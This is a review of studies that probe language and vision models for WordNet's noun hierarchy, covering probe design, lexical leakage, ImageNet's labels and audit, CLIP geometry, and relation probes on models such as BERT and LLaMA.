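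The Leacock-Chodorow score, which NLTK also offers, ranks noun pairs in the same order as path length and does not correct for how deep the two concepts are. Its formula is −log(p/2d), where p is the path length, counted in concepts rather than links, and d is the depth of the whole hierarchy, which is the same for every pair of nouns. For dog and cat, NLTK gives 2.03, which corresponds to a p of 5 and a d of 19.

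### Choosing negative examples

The choice of negative examples determines how difficult the test is. He and colleagues used all the remaining tokens in the vocabulary, weighted so that positive and negative examples counted equally. These tokens include punctuation, fragments of words and foreign text, which are easy to tell apart from English nouns. The researchers separately checked how well a probe would do with simple properties such as a token's length and frequency.

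Easy negatives can also hide a failure to distinguish levels of the hierarchy. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, with 200 for mammals and 300 for other animals. A probe that labelled all animals, and nothing else, as mammals would get all 200 mammals right and be wrong about only 300 of the 49,800 negatives. Its balanced accuracy would be 99.7%, the average of 100% and 99.4%. If the negatives were only the other animals, the same probe would score 50%. A test of whether a model distinguishes mammals from other animals therefore needs negatives such as birds and reptiles.

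Using all remaining tokens as negative examples also creates some false labels. He and colleagues added capitalised forms to their lists but not plurals, so the plural of an animal word counts as a non-animal even when the singular counts as an animal. Animal words that their ambiguity rule removed also count as non-animals. These errors probably make the probe slightly worse, since they train it to separate some singulars from their plurals.

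Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector using only the words in the category, so they didn't need negative examples. They then checked that random words had values close to zero along the category's direction.

When the examples are pairs of words, WordNet's other relations provide harder negatives than unrelated pairs do. Cao and colleagues' probe had to distinguish hypernyms from hyponyms, parts, wholes, synonyms and antonyms, as well as from 500,000 unrelated pairs. They excluded pairs from the same sentence, because words that occur together might give the probe a shortcut. Diera and Scherp used 1,000 pairs for each of four relations and 1,000 random pairs, with three prompts per pair, for a total of 15,000 examples.

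### Keeping training words out of the test

A probe may do well on a test set only because the training set contains almost the same words, a problem called lexical leakage. For example, the tokens "dog" and "Dogs" are likely to have similar vectors, so a probe trained to label "dog" as an animal may also label "Dogs" correctly without having learned much about animals in general.

Park and colleagues' test is open to this problem. They randomly split each synset's words, using 70% for training and 30% for testing. The lists already contained plurals and capitalised forms, and the study doesn't describe any step to keep forms of the same word together. "Dog" could therefore be in the training set and "Dogs" in the test set. This should happen often. If a word has four forms and each has a 70% chance of going into training, any form in the test set has a 97% chance of having at least one of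 the other three in training (1 − 0.3³).

The shuffled control cannot detect the leakage. Shuffling gives each token another token's vector, which destroys the similarity between "dog" and "Dogs" as well as that between "dog" and "horse". Either similarity could explain why the real vectors do better than the shuffled ones.

He and colleagues measured the effect in their own data. They first split the tokens at random, with two thirds for training. Of the 3,249 category tokens in their test sets, 1,199 (37%) had a variant of the same lemma in the training set. They then repeated the test on Pythia-160M, keeping all spellings of a lemma on the same side of the split. The median balanced accuracy for the fully trained model fell from 0.874 to 0.841.

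For most categories, leakage had inflated the results only a little. The exception was nouns for relations, which had 24 tokens from just 14 lemmas. This category stayed at chance level (0.5) in the repeated test, so its earlier success had come entirely from variants. The result is somewhat reassuring for Park and colleagues' study, but their lists also contained plurals, which give more opportunities for leakage.

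Current software makes it easy to keep variants together. For this, He and colleagues used StratifiedGroupKFold, from the Python library scikit-learn, which never splits a group between training and testing. They grouped terms that differed only in spaces or capitals. This would not be enough for Park and colleagues' lists, because "dog" and "dogs" would be in different groups. The researcher would first have to reduce plurals to singulars, for instance with Morphy.

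Even then, synonyms can fall on both sides of the split. "Car", for example, shares a synset with "auto", "automobile" and "motorcar". A stricter split would keep whole synsets together, though the need for this is less clear. Recognising "automobile" as a vehicle after training on "car" requires some information about meaning, whereas "Dogs" may resemble "dog" mostly because it is the same word.

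Leakage can be worse with pairs. "Animal" is the more general word in most of its pairs, so a probe can learn to answer "hypernym" whenever "animal" appears. Cao and colleagues describe an early demonstration by Ravichander and colleagues, who tested the language model BERT in 2020. The probe's accuracy was above 0.90 when it had seen the more specific word of each test pair in training, but below 0.60, which is close to chance, when both words were new.

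Cao and colleagues therefore divided their lemmas into four groups, trained on three and tested on the fourth, using each group in turn as the test set. They discarded any pair with one lemma in the training groups and the other in the test group. If the groups are random and equal in size, each round leaves about 9 in 16 pairs for training and 1 in 16 for testing, and the other 6 in 16 are discarded.

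This leaves few distinct examples of rare relations for testing. The dataset's 95,066 antonym pairs are repeated occurrences of just 137 pairs of senses, and a typical test would include about nine of those 137. To reduce the effect of chance, Cao and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times with different groups. Diera and Scherp also kept lemmas separate, with a single split of 80% for training and 20% for testing.

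Cao and colleagues guarded against another kind of leakage. They wanted to know whether a probe that has learned that a robin is a bird and a bird is an animal would also classify "animal" as a hypernym of "robin". They trained the probe only on direct links and saved the indirect ones, between two and nine links long, for the test, because the probe could otherwise have learned the indirect pairs as examples.

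### The five datasets compared

| Study | What has a label | Ambiguous words | Extra parents | Negatives | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 593 noun and 364 verb categories, at least 50 words each | No filter described | All kept for collecting words, one for comparing vectors | Random words, for testing only | 70/30 by token, separately for each category |
| He and colleagues | 35 supersenses, at least 20 tokens each | At least 60% of a word's synsets must agree | Do not arise | All other tokens | Two thirds to one third by token, then repeated by lemma |
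| Nava and Wyart | 11,735 synsets, one word each | Word with the highest score for each synset | Deepest parent | None, as the main test has no probe | None in the main test |
| Cao and colleagues | Pairs of nouns from SemCor in six relations | Annotators' labels | Pairs with more than one distance left out | 500,000 unrelated pairs, and the other relations | Four groups of lemmas |
| Diera and Scherp | 1,000 pairs for each of four relations | No filter described | Do not arise | 1,000 random pairs, and the other relations | 80/20 by lemma |

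The numbers in the second column are not comparable. Park and colleagues' 593 categories overlap heavily (every word for a mammal is also a word for an animal, for example), so they provide much less evidence than 593 separate categories would. Accuracy figures from different studies are not directly comparable either, because random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50% on one of He and colleagues' supersenses but an accuracy of only 20% on Diera and Scherp's five equally common labels.

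## What has WordNet shown about image models?

Image classifiers group pictures much as WordNet groups the corresponding nouns, even when they haven't been given the hierarchy. This is partly because related things tend to look alike. Researchers have found a rough version of the hierarchy in raw pixels and a much clearer one in trained networks. Most of these tests use pictures from ImageNet.

### How ImageNet got its labels

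ImageNet's creators wanted to illustrate the nouns of English. According to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), they took their categories from WordNet's noun synsets and queried several search engines for pictures of each one, in several languages. Only about 10% of the results showed the right concept, so paid workers read each synset's WordNet definition and selected the pictures that matched it. The team kept the pictures on which enough workers agreed.

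The full ImageNet collection has 14,197,122 images for 21,841 synsets. But "ImageNet" usually means a subset of 1,000 categories, with about 1.4 million images, used in a yearly competition. These categories are all at the bottom of the hierarchy, so none of them includes another.

The more general labels need no extra annotation. A picture labelled as a Pembroke corgi is also a picture of a corgi, a dog, a mammal and an animal, because WordNet places Pembroke under all of these. Since each label is a synset, ambiguous words such as "crane" cause less trouble than in tests on language models.

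### Which categories do networks confuse?

In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017), Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues looked for the hierarchy in the mistakes of convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, layer after layer. They ran networks that others had trained on the 1,000 categories, and counted how often the networks mistook each category for each of the others on a validation set of 50,000 pictures. They arranged the counts in a table with similar categories next to each other. More than 98% of the errors fell into two blocks, one for natural things such as animals and plants and one for artefacts such as vehicles and devices.

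Alsallakh and colleagues found the same grouping when they ordered the categories by WordNet, which does not depend on the errors. This is stronger evidence than blocks found by rearranging a table to bring them out, since that will usually produce some. The figure of 98% is also far above chance. If the two blocks were equal in size, random errors would stay within one block only about half the time.

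AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, also learned the broad groups first. The two blocks were visible after one pass through the training pictures. Smaller groups emerged during the second pass, and by the end of training most of the remaining confusions were within narrow groups. Alsallakh and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the output of each layer. Early layers separated the broad groups almost as well as the final output did, while separating similar categories required deeper layers. This shows that the broad groups can be decoded from early layers, but not that later layers use them.

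Single neurons seemed to respond more to an object's appearance than to its category. They recognised birds and mammals by shape and pose, and fishes partly by the background. Some neurons that responded to wheeled vehicles also responded to mammals, because they detected a pose that both groups share. The researchers found no neuron that clearly separated devices from everything else.

After examining what the networks had learned by themselves, the researchers imposed a hierarchy on AlexNet by adding branches that had to sort pictures into groups during training. The first layer had to distinguish three broad groups, and later layers more. The researchers removed the branches after training. The share of pictures whose correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses fell from 19.6% to 13.0%, and the error rate for its single best guess from 42.6% to 34.3%.

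The researchers compared their network with the standard AlexNet, not with a version trained on arbitrary groups. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from giving the early layers a more direct training signal. The researchers had also chosen groups that each layer already separated well, so the result doesn't show that WordNet's own groups are the best ones for training.

### Categories that don't look alike

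The problem with devices is common, since WordNet often groups things by what they are for. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) ran into it in *BREEDS*, when they wanted to know whether a network that had learned "dog" from poodles and terriers would recognise a dalmatian as a dog. They needed to group ImageNet's narrow categories into broad ones, and WordNet's groupings did not suit this. WordNet lists both umbrellas and roofs as coverings, though they look nothing alike. Its dog branch is 25 times as large as its cat branch, so a concept's depth is a poor guide to how specific it is. Concepts with several parents would also have produced overlapping categories.

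They rebuilt the hierarchy by hand. They removed concepts such as "covering" that say nothing about appearance, and put concepts of similar specificity at the same distance from the top, so that dog, cat and flower share a level. They also dropped some ImageNet categories that did not fit anywhere. In the result, every concept has one parent. From this tree they made four tasks:

| Task | Broad categories | ImageNet categories in each | Examples |
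|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 20 | mammal, appliance |
| Entity-30 | 30 | 8 | fruit, carnivore |
| Living-17 | 17 | 4 | ape, bear |
| Non-living-26 | 26 | 4 | fence, ball |

Each task randomly split the narrow categories between training and testing. The networks did well on new pictures of the categories they had trained on, but in most cases their accuracy dropped by more than 30% on the held-out categories. An ordinary test would have missed this drop because it uses the same breeds in training and testing, so a network can learn each breed separately and label them all "dog", much as a probe on words can succeed through lexical leakage. Retraining the last layer on the new categories recovered only part of the lost accuracy, so the final classification step was not the only problem.

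People coped much better than the networks. Santurkar and colleagues showed paid annotators two unnamed groups of pictures and asked which group each new picture belonged to. The annotators' accuracy dropped only slightly when the new pictures came from unfamiliar narrow categories, though their scores are not directly comparable with the networks' because they only had to choose between two groups. They also did better with the rebuilt categories than with ones taken directly from WordNet, which suggests that the rebuilding brought the hierarchy closer to how things look.

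### The audit of the people categories

ImageNet's categories of people had more serious problems. The full collection has 2,832 such categories, with nearly 1.2 million pictures. ImageNet's creators had removed synsets that WordNet's definitions marked as offensive or derogatory, but many other offensive ones remained, including racial and sexual slurs.

Yang and colleagues had 12 graduate students flag every category that was offensive or that, like a religion or sexual orientation, could offend if applied to someone inappropriately. The 1,593 categories they flagged contained 600,040 pictures. Crowd workers then rated how easily each of the remaining 1,239 categories brought an image to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). "Rock star" scored 4.86 and "hobbyist" 1.20. Only 158 categories scored 4 or more.

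The researchers announced that they would remove the 1,593 flagged categories from ImageNet. They advised against training on another 1,081 that were inoffensive but hard to picture. Excluding both groups would leave 133,697 pictures of people. Most experiments are unaffected, because the usual 1,000 categories include only three kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player).

The audit also shows how a category can be easy to decode for the wrong reason. Yang and colleagues trained a network on 143 of the inoffensive categories. Its accuracy was 63.8% on those that were easy to picture and 53.0% on the others. Yet it reached 89% on "ancient" (a person who lived in ancient times), even though that category had an imageability score of only 2.5. The search engines had returned many pictures of ancient artefacts, and some workers had accepted them without reading the definition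 carefully. A probe could do equally well on this category without detecting anything about people.

### A model trained without labels

A network trained on ImageNet's labels has at least learned the bottom level of the hierarchy from people. DINOv2, a widely used image model, learned from pictures without any labels. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether it had nevertheless formed categories like WordNet's. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites representations as sums of a few learned features, on each of DINOv2's 40 layers. Each autoencoder had 12,288 features. For every feature, they listed the ImageNet categories that activated it and found the lowest WordNet concept that includes them all. They then calculated

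coverage = categories that activate the feature / all ImageNet categories under that concept

At layer 24, for example, one feature responded to seven kinds of bird. Its coverage was 0.119, because it responded to 7 of the 59 birds among ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Ninety features at layer 36 responded to more than one category and had a coverage of 1, so each matched a WordNet concept completely. These concepts included whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and the group that contains sharks and rays.

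This probe tested a hierarchy the model already had. It found real matches, but they make up less than 1% of the features at that layer. Some groups are also very small. The 1,000 categories include only two whales, the grey whale and the killer whale, so a feature that responds to both gets a perfect score, even though it may be responding to a large dark shape in the water.

Olson and colleagues found almost no information about categories in the early layers, whereas Alsallakh and colleagues could already separate broad groups there. This may be because Olson and colleagues examined only DINOv2's summary vector for the whole picture, while the early layers may keep such information in the vectors for separate patches. Olson and colleagues write in their discussion that early layers match the hierarchy more closely, but their own measurements show the opposite.

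### Imposing WordNet on CLIP

Much of the recent work is on vision-language models, which handle both pictures and text. The best known is CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder. Its training brings the vectors for a picture and its caption closer together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart, and does not use any hierarchy.

Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, mainly impose WordNet on CLIP's vectors. They want a classifier to explain its answer by a path such as animal, mammal, cat. To get a vector for each ImageNet category, they average CLIP's vectors for its pictures, and to get a vector for each broader concept, they average the vectors of its children. They can then write a category as a series of steps down the hierarchy:

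cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal)

For each new picture, the algorithm starts at the top of the hierarchy and considers only the children of the concept it has just chosen. It follows several paths at once, up to 32 on ImageNet, so one early mistake doesn't ruin the result. It recovered the correct concepts more accurately than a method that could choose from the whole hierarchy at every step. But an algorithm that can only follow WordNet's paths has an advantage when the score depends on matching them, so this result is weak evidence of how CLIP itself arranges concepts.

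They also took one measurement of CLIP's existing geometry. Park and colleagues had proposed that in language models, the step from a parent to its child is at right angles to the parent's vector. In CLIP, the cosine between the two (0 for a right angle, 1 for the same direction) was indeed close to zero, unlike the cosine for random pairings. However, much of this follows from the averaging. If a parent p is the average of n children c₁ to cₙ, then the products of the steps with the parent add up to

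(c₁ − p) · p + … + (cₙ − p) · p = n(p · p) − n(p · p) = 0

This holds for any set of children, related or not. For example, if the children are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the parent is (2, 1) and the steps are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The steps' dot products with the parent are 2 and −2, which average to zero even though neither step is at right angles to the parent. Random pairings don't have this property, so they are not a fair comparison. A better control would give each parent randomly chosen children and recalculate the averages.

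### Is the hierarchy already in the pixels?

In a follow-up, *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026) this time only measured hierarchical structure, without imposing any, and used shuffled hierarchies as a control. Their criterion was that a concept's vector should be more similar to those of every concept below it than to those of any concept in another branch. "Dog", for instance, should be closer to "corgi" than to "cat". For each concept, they calculated the percentage of concepts in other branches that broke this rule, after allowing for outliers. A perfect hierarchy would score 0%.

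| Vectors for the pictures | Violations with WordNet's hierarchy | Violations with a shuffled hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 26.5% | 51.0% |
| CLIP's image encoder before training | 27.9% | 56.8% |
| CLIP's image encoder after training | 3.0% | 32.9% |
| Independent random vectors | 76.0% | 76.3% |

Even a shuffled hierarchy did much better with trained CLIP vectors than with random ones, presumably because a parent's vector is an average over pictures and so resembles the concepts below it, whatever they are. The trained encoder's 3.0% should therefore be compared with the shuffled hierarchy's 32.9%, not with the 76% for random vectors. It is still far lower, which is good evidence that the geometry of CLIP's image vectors matches WordNet's branches.

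Raw pixels also had about half as many violations with the real hierarchy as with a shuffled one. Pixels contain colours and backgrounds, and many fish, for example, appear against blue water. The untrained encoder scored about the same as the pixels, so it had only preserved structure they already contained. If the network had been compared only with random vectors, it would have seemed to add structure that actually comes from the photographs.

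The text encoder was different. Before training it had many violations, and after training only a few, so it must have learned its hierarchy. Nguyen and colleagues explain this through captions. People may describe a picture of a labrador as "labrador", "dog" or "animal", so the word "dog" occurs with pictures of many breeds. In a simplified model of CLIP's training, the best vector for a word is proportional to

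average of the pictures with that caption − a multiple of the average of all pictures

The vector for "dog" therefore moves towards the middle of the dog pictures, and the word vectors take on the arrangement of the picture vectors. The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, a word can have no more violations than the picture vectors' violations and near-violations combined for the same concept. In simulations, violations rose substantially when they scrambled which pictures went with which general words but kept each word's frequency the same. However, the proof assumes that the picture vectors stay fixed, and the real CLIP vectors they examined did not meet one of its conditions, so it gives a plausible mechanism for CLIP but does not guarantee the result there.

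### Letting the model propose its own groups

All these tests measure how well the vectors fit WordNet's groups. In *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026) built groups from the vectors instead. For each of 13 vision-language models, they repeatedly merged the most similar categories until they had a tree. They used WordNet only to name each group, choosing the concept with the closest text vector. They judged the trees using three other hierarchies, SUMO, OpenCyc and Yago.

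Some of the groups were odd. One model's picture vectors grouped birds with deer under "avifaunal", which means relating to bird life. On average, trees from text vectors agreed with the human-made hierarchies slightly better than trees from picture vectors. The difference was statistically significant, but only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. Picture vectors were clearly better for telling categories apart.

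Merging always produces a tree, even if the model has no such hierarchy, so Schwalbe and colleagues also tested whether the trees reflected how the models classify. They classified pictures by starting at the top of the tree and choosing the closest branch at each step. With ten categories, this method was right 82% of the time, compared with 87% when they chose the closest category directly. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the figures were 18% and 67.5%. A large tree of this kind therefore describes the models' classifications poorly.

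In a separate experiment, the researchers imposed a different hierarchy by training a small network to move the vectors. When they swapped two of ten categories in the tree, one CLIP model's accuracy fell from 96% to 86%.

### Does a language model learn more of the hierarchy from pictures?

Many vision-language models are language models that developers have trained further on pictures. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared seven such models with the language models they came from. They imposed no hierarchy on the models and tested both kinds using only text. A typical item describes a scene containing a dog and asks whether there are any mammals. The researchers took general words such as "mammal" from WordNet, leaving out abstract ones such as "entity". To get an item right, a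 model also had to answer no to four questions about categories that didn't apply, such as whether there was any fruit, so guessing would succeed about once in 32 tries.

In six of the seven pairs, the model with image training did better. It could have learned more about which things belong to which categories, or become better at applying what it already knew. When Qin and colleagues asked the models directly whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. They also compared the models' unembedding vectors with WordNet's path similarity, using a method from Park and colleagues. The correlations were between 0.38 and 0.43 and differed by no more than 0.01 within each pair, so the geometry had barely changed.

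The difference appeared when the models processed the questions. In the one pair that Qin and colleagues examined closely, the model with picture training separated questions about correct categories from those about wrong ones more cleanly. The similarity between "dog" in the description and "mammal" in the question was also a better predictor of correct answers for this model than for the other. Both findings fit the idea that picture training helps a model apply the hierarchy, but they are correlations, because the researchers did not alter the representations to see whether the answers changed.

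Appearance may be part of the explanation here too. The model with picture training did better on categories whose members looked alike, as measured on a separate collection of photographs. For the original language model, the link was weaker and not statistically significant. The benefit of picture training was small for a category as varied as "animal".

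## Can probes recover WordNet's relations from word vectors?

Probes can recover WordNet's relations only partly. A probe given the vectors for "robin" and "bird" can often identify "bird" as the more general concept, but its accuracy drops sharply when neither word was in its training data. Researchers have also looked for maps that make the distances between vectors match path lengths in WordNet. These maps fitted very well in an early test on words from the same sentence, but much less well in a later test on nouns from across WordNet.

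### Does the probe compare the two words?

Researchers were training classifiers on pairs of words well before today's language models. They used static word vectors, such as those from word2vec, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. In 2015 Omer Levy and colleagues found that these classifiers mostly learned a property of one word, not a relation between two. As described earlier, a classifier can accept any pair with "animal" as the general word because "animal" is a typical hypernym. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) calls this shortcut lexical memorisation.

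For the simplest classifiers, the problem follows from the algebra. Suppose the researcher joins the vectors x and y end to end and trains a linear classifier on the result. Its score is

score(x, y) = a · x + b · y + c

where training sets a, b and c. Nothing in this formula compares x with y, so

score(dog, animal) + score(apple, fruit) = score(dog, fruit) + score(apple, animal)

If both true pairs on the left get a positive score, at least one of the false pairs on the right must too. More flexible models can make the same kind of mistake. The regression models in *HyperLex* (2016) gave a high score to the pair "plant" and "animal", although no plant is an animal.

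The usual remedy is to keep the test words out of the training set, but this may not be enough. *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) suggests that classifiers learn which regions of the vector space contain typical hypernyms. In one dataset, "device" was a training word and "appliance" a test word. Because their vectors are similar, a classifier trained to accept "device" as a hypernym can also accept "appliance", again without using the other word in the pair.

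### BERT with familiar and unfamiliar words

BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words, could complete "A robin is a ..." with "bird", which gave some reason in 2020 to hope that newer models would do better. In *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) tested whether this ability reflected a general grasp of hypernymy. They started from nine everyday categories (bird, insect, fish, vehicle, tool, building, tree, flower and vegetable) and took words below them from WordNet, keeping only nouns with a single sense. This gave them 576 sentences to complete, and they drew the pairs for the probe from the same material.

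For each word in a pair, the researchers found a Wikipedia sentence containing it and took BERT's vector for the word in that sentence. They gave the probe both vectors, their difference and their entry-by-entry product, so that it could compare the words directly. The negative examples were fairly hard. For instance, "skyscraper" might be paired with "vehicle", which is also a kind of object. Half the pairs were true, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

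Cao and colleagues report that the probe's accuracy was above 0.90 when one word of each test pair had appeared in training, but below 0.60 when neither had. In their summary, the word seen in training is the specific one, but Ravichander and colleagues themselves say it was the general one, such as "bird".

A probe trained on "bird" and "insect" can learn to recognise birds and insects separately, then use this to judge new words such as "robin". It would score well without learning a general rule for when one concept includes another. The result above 0.90 is therefore good evidence that BERT's vectors encode these categories, but weak evidence that they encode hypernymy as a relation. The low score is harder to interpret because, with only nine categories, the probe was trained on very few general words and might have missed a relation that was there.

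BERT's own answers were inconsistent too. It had to choose among the nine categories, first in the singular ("A robin is a ...") and then in the plural ("Robins are ..."). It was right for 67.5% of the singular sentences and 44.1% of the plural ones, but got both versions right for only 36.6% of the words. Its top choice for "aircraft are" was "fish", and for "cars are" it was "trees". Choosing the category with the nearest word2vec vector got both versions right more often, for 43.8% of the words. The correct category was among BERT's five best guesses from its whole vocabulary for 49% of this larger set, compared with 100% of an earlier set of only 18 sentences.

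### Is a robin an animal because a bird is one?

Two groups tested whether BERT's vectors reflect the transitivity of hypernymy.

In a 2021 study summarised by Cao and colleagues, Carlos Aspillaga, Marcelo Mendoza and Alvaro Soto took 230,215 hypernym pairs from a collection of WordNet definitions in which people had marked the sense of each word. They trained a probe to estimate how likely each pair was to be a hypernym pair, then used the estimates to rebuild a hierarchy and compared it with WordNet's. Models like BERT, which fill in hidden words, did better than both static vectors and models that predict the next word.

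In *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, Lin and Ng (2022) asked the question more directly. They picked a concept at the bottom of WordNet, followed its links to the top, and chose three concepts A, B and C along the way, such as humanoid, automaton and artifact. They took BERT's vectors for the words as they appear in WordNet's example sentences. Their probe, which had no weights to train, joined the two vectors of a pair end to end, found the closest pair in the training set and copied its label.

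The probe classified 72.6% of the test pairs correctly, and 65.2% of the true ones. It classified A as a kind of C in 66.2% of cases, and in 82.4% of the cases where it had classified both A–B and B–C correctly. Lin and Ng concluded that BERT's predictions are not fully transitive.

Neither the rise to 82.4% nor the remaining errors say much about BERT, because the probe has no way of combining two judgements. When it joins vectors end to end, the squared distance between two pairs is just

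distance² = |x − x′|² + |y − y′|²

The pair A–C takes its lower word from A–B and its upper word from B–C. If both of those pairs were easy to recognise, A is probably a typical specific word and C a typical general one, which makes A–C easy as well. A probe could also beat chance by detecting how general the words were. In every true pair the second concept was more general than the first, while the false pairs combined concepts from random levels of different branches.

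Cao and colleagues also object that both studies trained probes on direct and indirect links together, which their own design avoids. Lin and Ng's training set, for instance, contained all three pairs from each trio.

### Six relations and three kinds of language model

Cao and colleagues ran the most thorough of these tests, on the SemCor pairs described earlier, with the test words kept out of training. The probe had to choose among seven labels, which were hypernym, hyponym, whole, part, synonym, antonym and unrelated. (Diera and Scherp set a similar task with five labels for smaller models such as GPT-2.)

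The probe was bilinear, which means that it multiplies the entries of one vector by those of the other. If w and v are the two words' vectors, the score for relation r is

score_r(w, v) = wᵀ M_r v = sum over all i and j of w_i × M_r[i, j] × v_j

where M_r is a square table of weights that the probe learns for that relation. It then turns the seven scores into probabilities in the same way that a language model does with its tokens.

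For a given word w and relation r, the product wᵀM_r is a direction, and the score measures how far v lies along it. If "dog" is the first word, its hypernyms should lie far along one direction and its parts far along another. Unlike the linear classifier on joined vectors, this probe can use a different direction for each word.

The researchers tested three models, each of a different kind. ModernBERT, like BERT, fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. LLaDA, a diffusion model, also uses both sides but fills in the text over several rounds. LLaMA-3.1-8B predicts the next word from the preceding text alone. The researchers used fastText, which produces static vectors, as a baseline.

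As a control, the researchers gave every word occurrence a vector of random numbers and trained the probe again. With random vectors, a probe can learn only how common each label is. The table below shows the probe's F1 score with the real vectors minus its score with the random ones, so zero means the real vectors did no better. F1 is high only if the probe finds most of the pairs with a given label and rarely applies that label wrongly.

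| How the second word relates to the first | fastText | ModernBERT | LLaDA | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernym | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Hyponym | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Whole | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Part | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Synonym | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Antonym | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Unrelated | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

The vectors clearly contain some information about hypernymy, even for new words, but the probe was far better at spotting unrelated pairs than at naming any relation. With LLaMA's vectors, it scored 0.49 on hypernyms, against 0.24 with random vectors. On wholes it scored only 0.32, but the score with random vectors was just 0.05 because such pairs are rarer. Subtracting the random-vector scores therefore makes hypernyms and wholes look about equally easy, although the probe was more reliable on hypernyms.

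The control is also limited because random vectors contain no information about how general or common a word is. A probe that relied on such clues, much as the older classifiers did with "device" and "appliance", would still outperform the control.

### Direction and longer chains

Cao and colleagues also swapped the two words in each pair and counted the pair as correct only if the probe labelled both orders correctly. Since "bird" is a hypernym of "robin", for example, the probe should label the reversed pair "hyponym". With LLaMA's vectors, it labelled both orders correctly for 25% of hypernym pairs, 18 percentage points more than with random vectors. For synonyms, whose label should stay the same, the figure was only 3%.

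Swapping the words turns wᵀM_r v into vᵀM_r w, which equals wᵀM_rᵀv. To pass this test, the table of weights for hyponyms must therefore be roughly the table for hypernyms with rows and columns exchanged, and the table for synonyms must be symmetric. The researchers deliberately left these rules out of the probe, and removed reversed pairs from the training data, to see whether the rules would emerge. When they don't, the reason may lie in the vectors, but a shortage of training pairs would have the same effect.

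The transitivity test trained the probe on direct links only, then had it classify pairs between two and nine links apart. LLaMA scored 0.15 above random vectors for hypernyms and 0.12 above them for hyponyms. Its lead stayed above 0.10 for pairs up to six links apart, but it fell below random vectors at nine. ModernBERT did somewhat worse than LLaMA, and LLaDA and fastText did worse than random vectors on average. These results are much less favourable than Lin and Ng's 82.4%, but they come from a fairer test.

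The decline with distance is understandable. Cao and colleagues give the example of "gym", whose direct hypernym is "building". Sentences about gyms and sentences about buildings both mention things being inside them. "Object" is a more distant hypernym of "gym", and it appears in sentences that have little to do with gyms.

Some of this information comes from the word itself and some from its sentence. To separate the two, the researchers hid the word in some runs and disrupted the model's access to the rest of the sentence in others. Hiding the word lowered LLaMA's hypernym score by 0.17, and disrupting the context lowered it by 0.06. In the other two language models, context mattered slightly more than the word. LLaMA has no access to the text after a word, so it has less context to lose, which partly explains the difference. On the longer chains, LLaMA did better with its context disrupted.

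### Can text alone teach these relations?

Cao and colleagues see the low scores, especially the one for synonyms, as possible evidence against the distributional view, a long-standing theory in linguistics that a word's meaning can be learned from the contexts in which it occurs. Language models learn from those contexts, but their vectors separate the relations poorly, with synonyms and antonyms worst.

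Scarce data alone doesn't explain the low score for synonyms. The dataset has 194,674 occurrences of synonym pairs and 186,536 of pairs linking a part to its whole, and random vectors scored about the same on both, but LLaMA scored 0.10 on synonyms and 0.27 on wholes. BERT also did poorly on synonyms in a 2021 experiment by Marcos Garcia, which Cao and colleagues describe. In one example, he replaced "coach" in "we're going to the airport by coach" first with "bus" and then with "bicycle". The vector for the original word should be closer to the one for its synonym. Across his examples, this was true less than half the time for BERT and more than half the time for static vectors.

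But the bilinear probe is badly suited to finding synonyms, which presumably lie close around a word in every direction. For a given first word, the probe can only divide the space with flat boundaries, and with seven labels each region has at most six of them. Enclosing a neighbourhood in a space of 4,096 dimensions takes at least 4,097. The probe can therefore learn that hypernyms lie in a particular direction from a word, but it can't draw a boundary around the word's neighbourhood. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a non-linear probe might do better, and mention synonyms in particular.

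This also helps explain why other researchers describe the evidence differently. In a summary of earlier work, *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) calls it well established that the geometry of language models encodes both synonymy and hypernymy. That statement can be true if synonyms simply have similar vectors. Cao and colleagues required synonyms to be distinguishable from hypernyms and other close relatives, which can be hard even when synonyms have similar vectors.

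The size of the probe is another reason for caution. LLaMA's vectors have 4,096 entries, so each relation needs 4,096² weights, or about 17 million, and the seven relations together need about 117 million. For hypernyms, the dataset has 3,571 distinct pairs of senses, and only about 2,000 of them would be available for training in each round. The same pairs recur in many sentences, which adds variety of context but no new examples of the relation. A probe this large could easily fit its training pairs and miss a pattern that would carry over to new words.

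Cao and colleagues also based their conclusions on results from each model's final layer. In a model like LLaMA, that layer is used to predict the next word, so it may be a poor place to look for the meaning of the current one. An appendix plots scores for other groups of layers.

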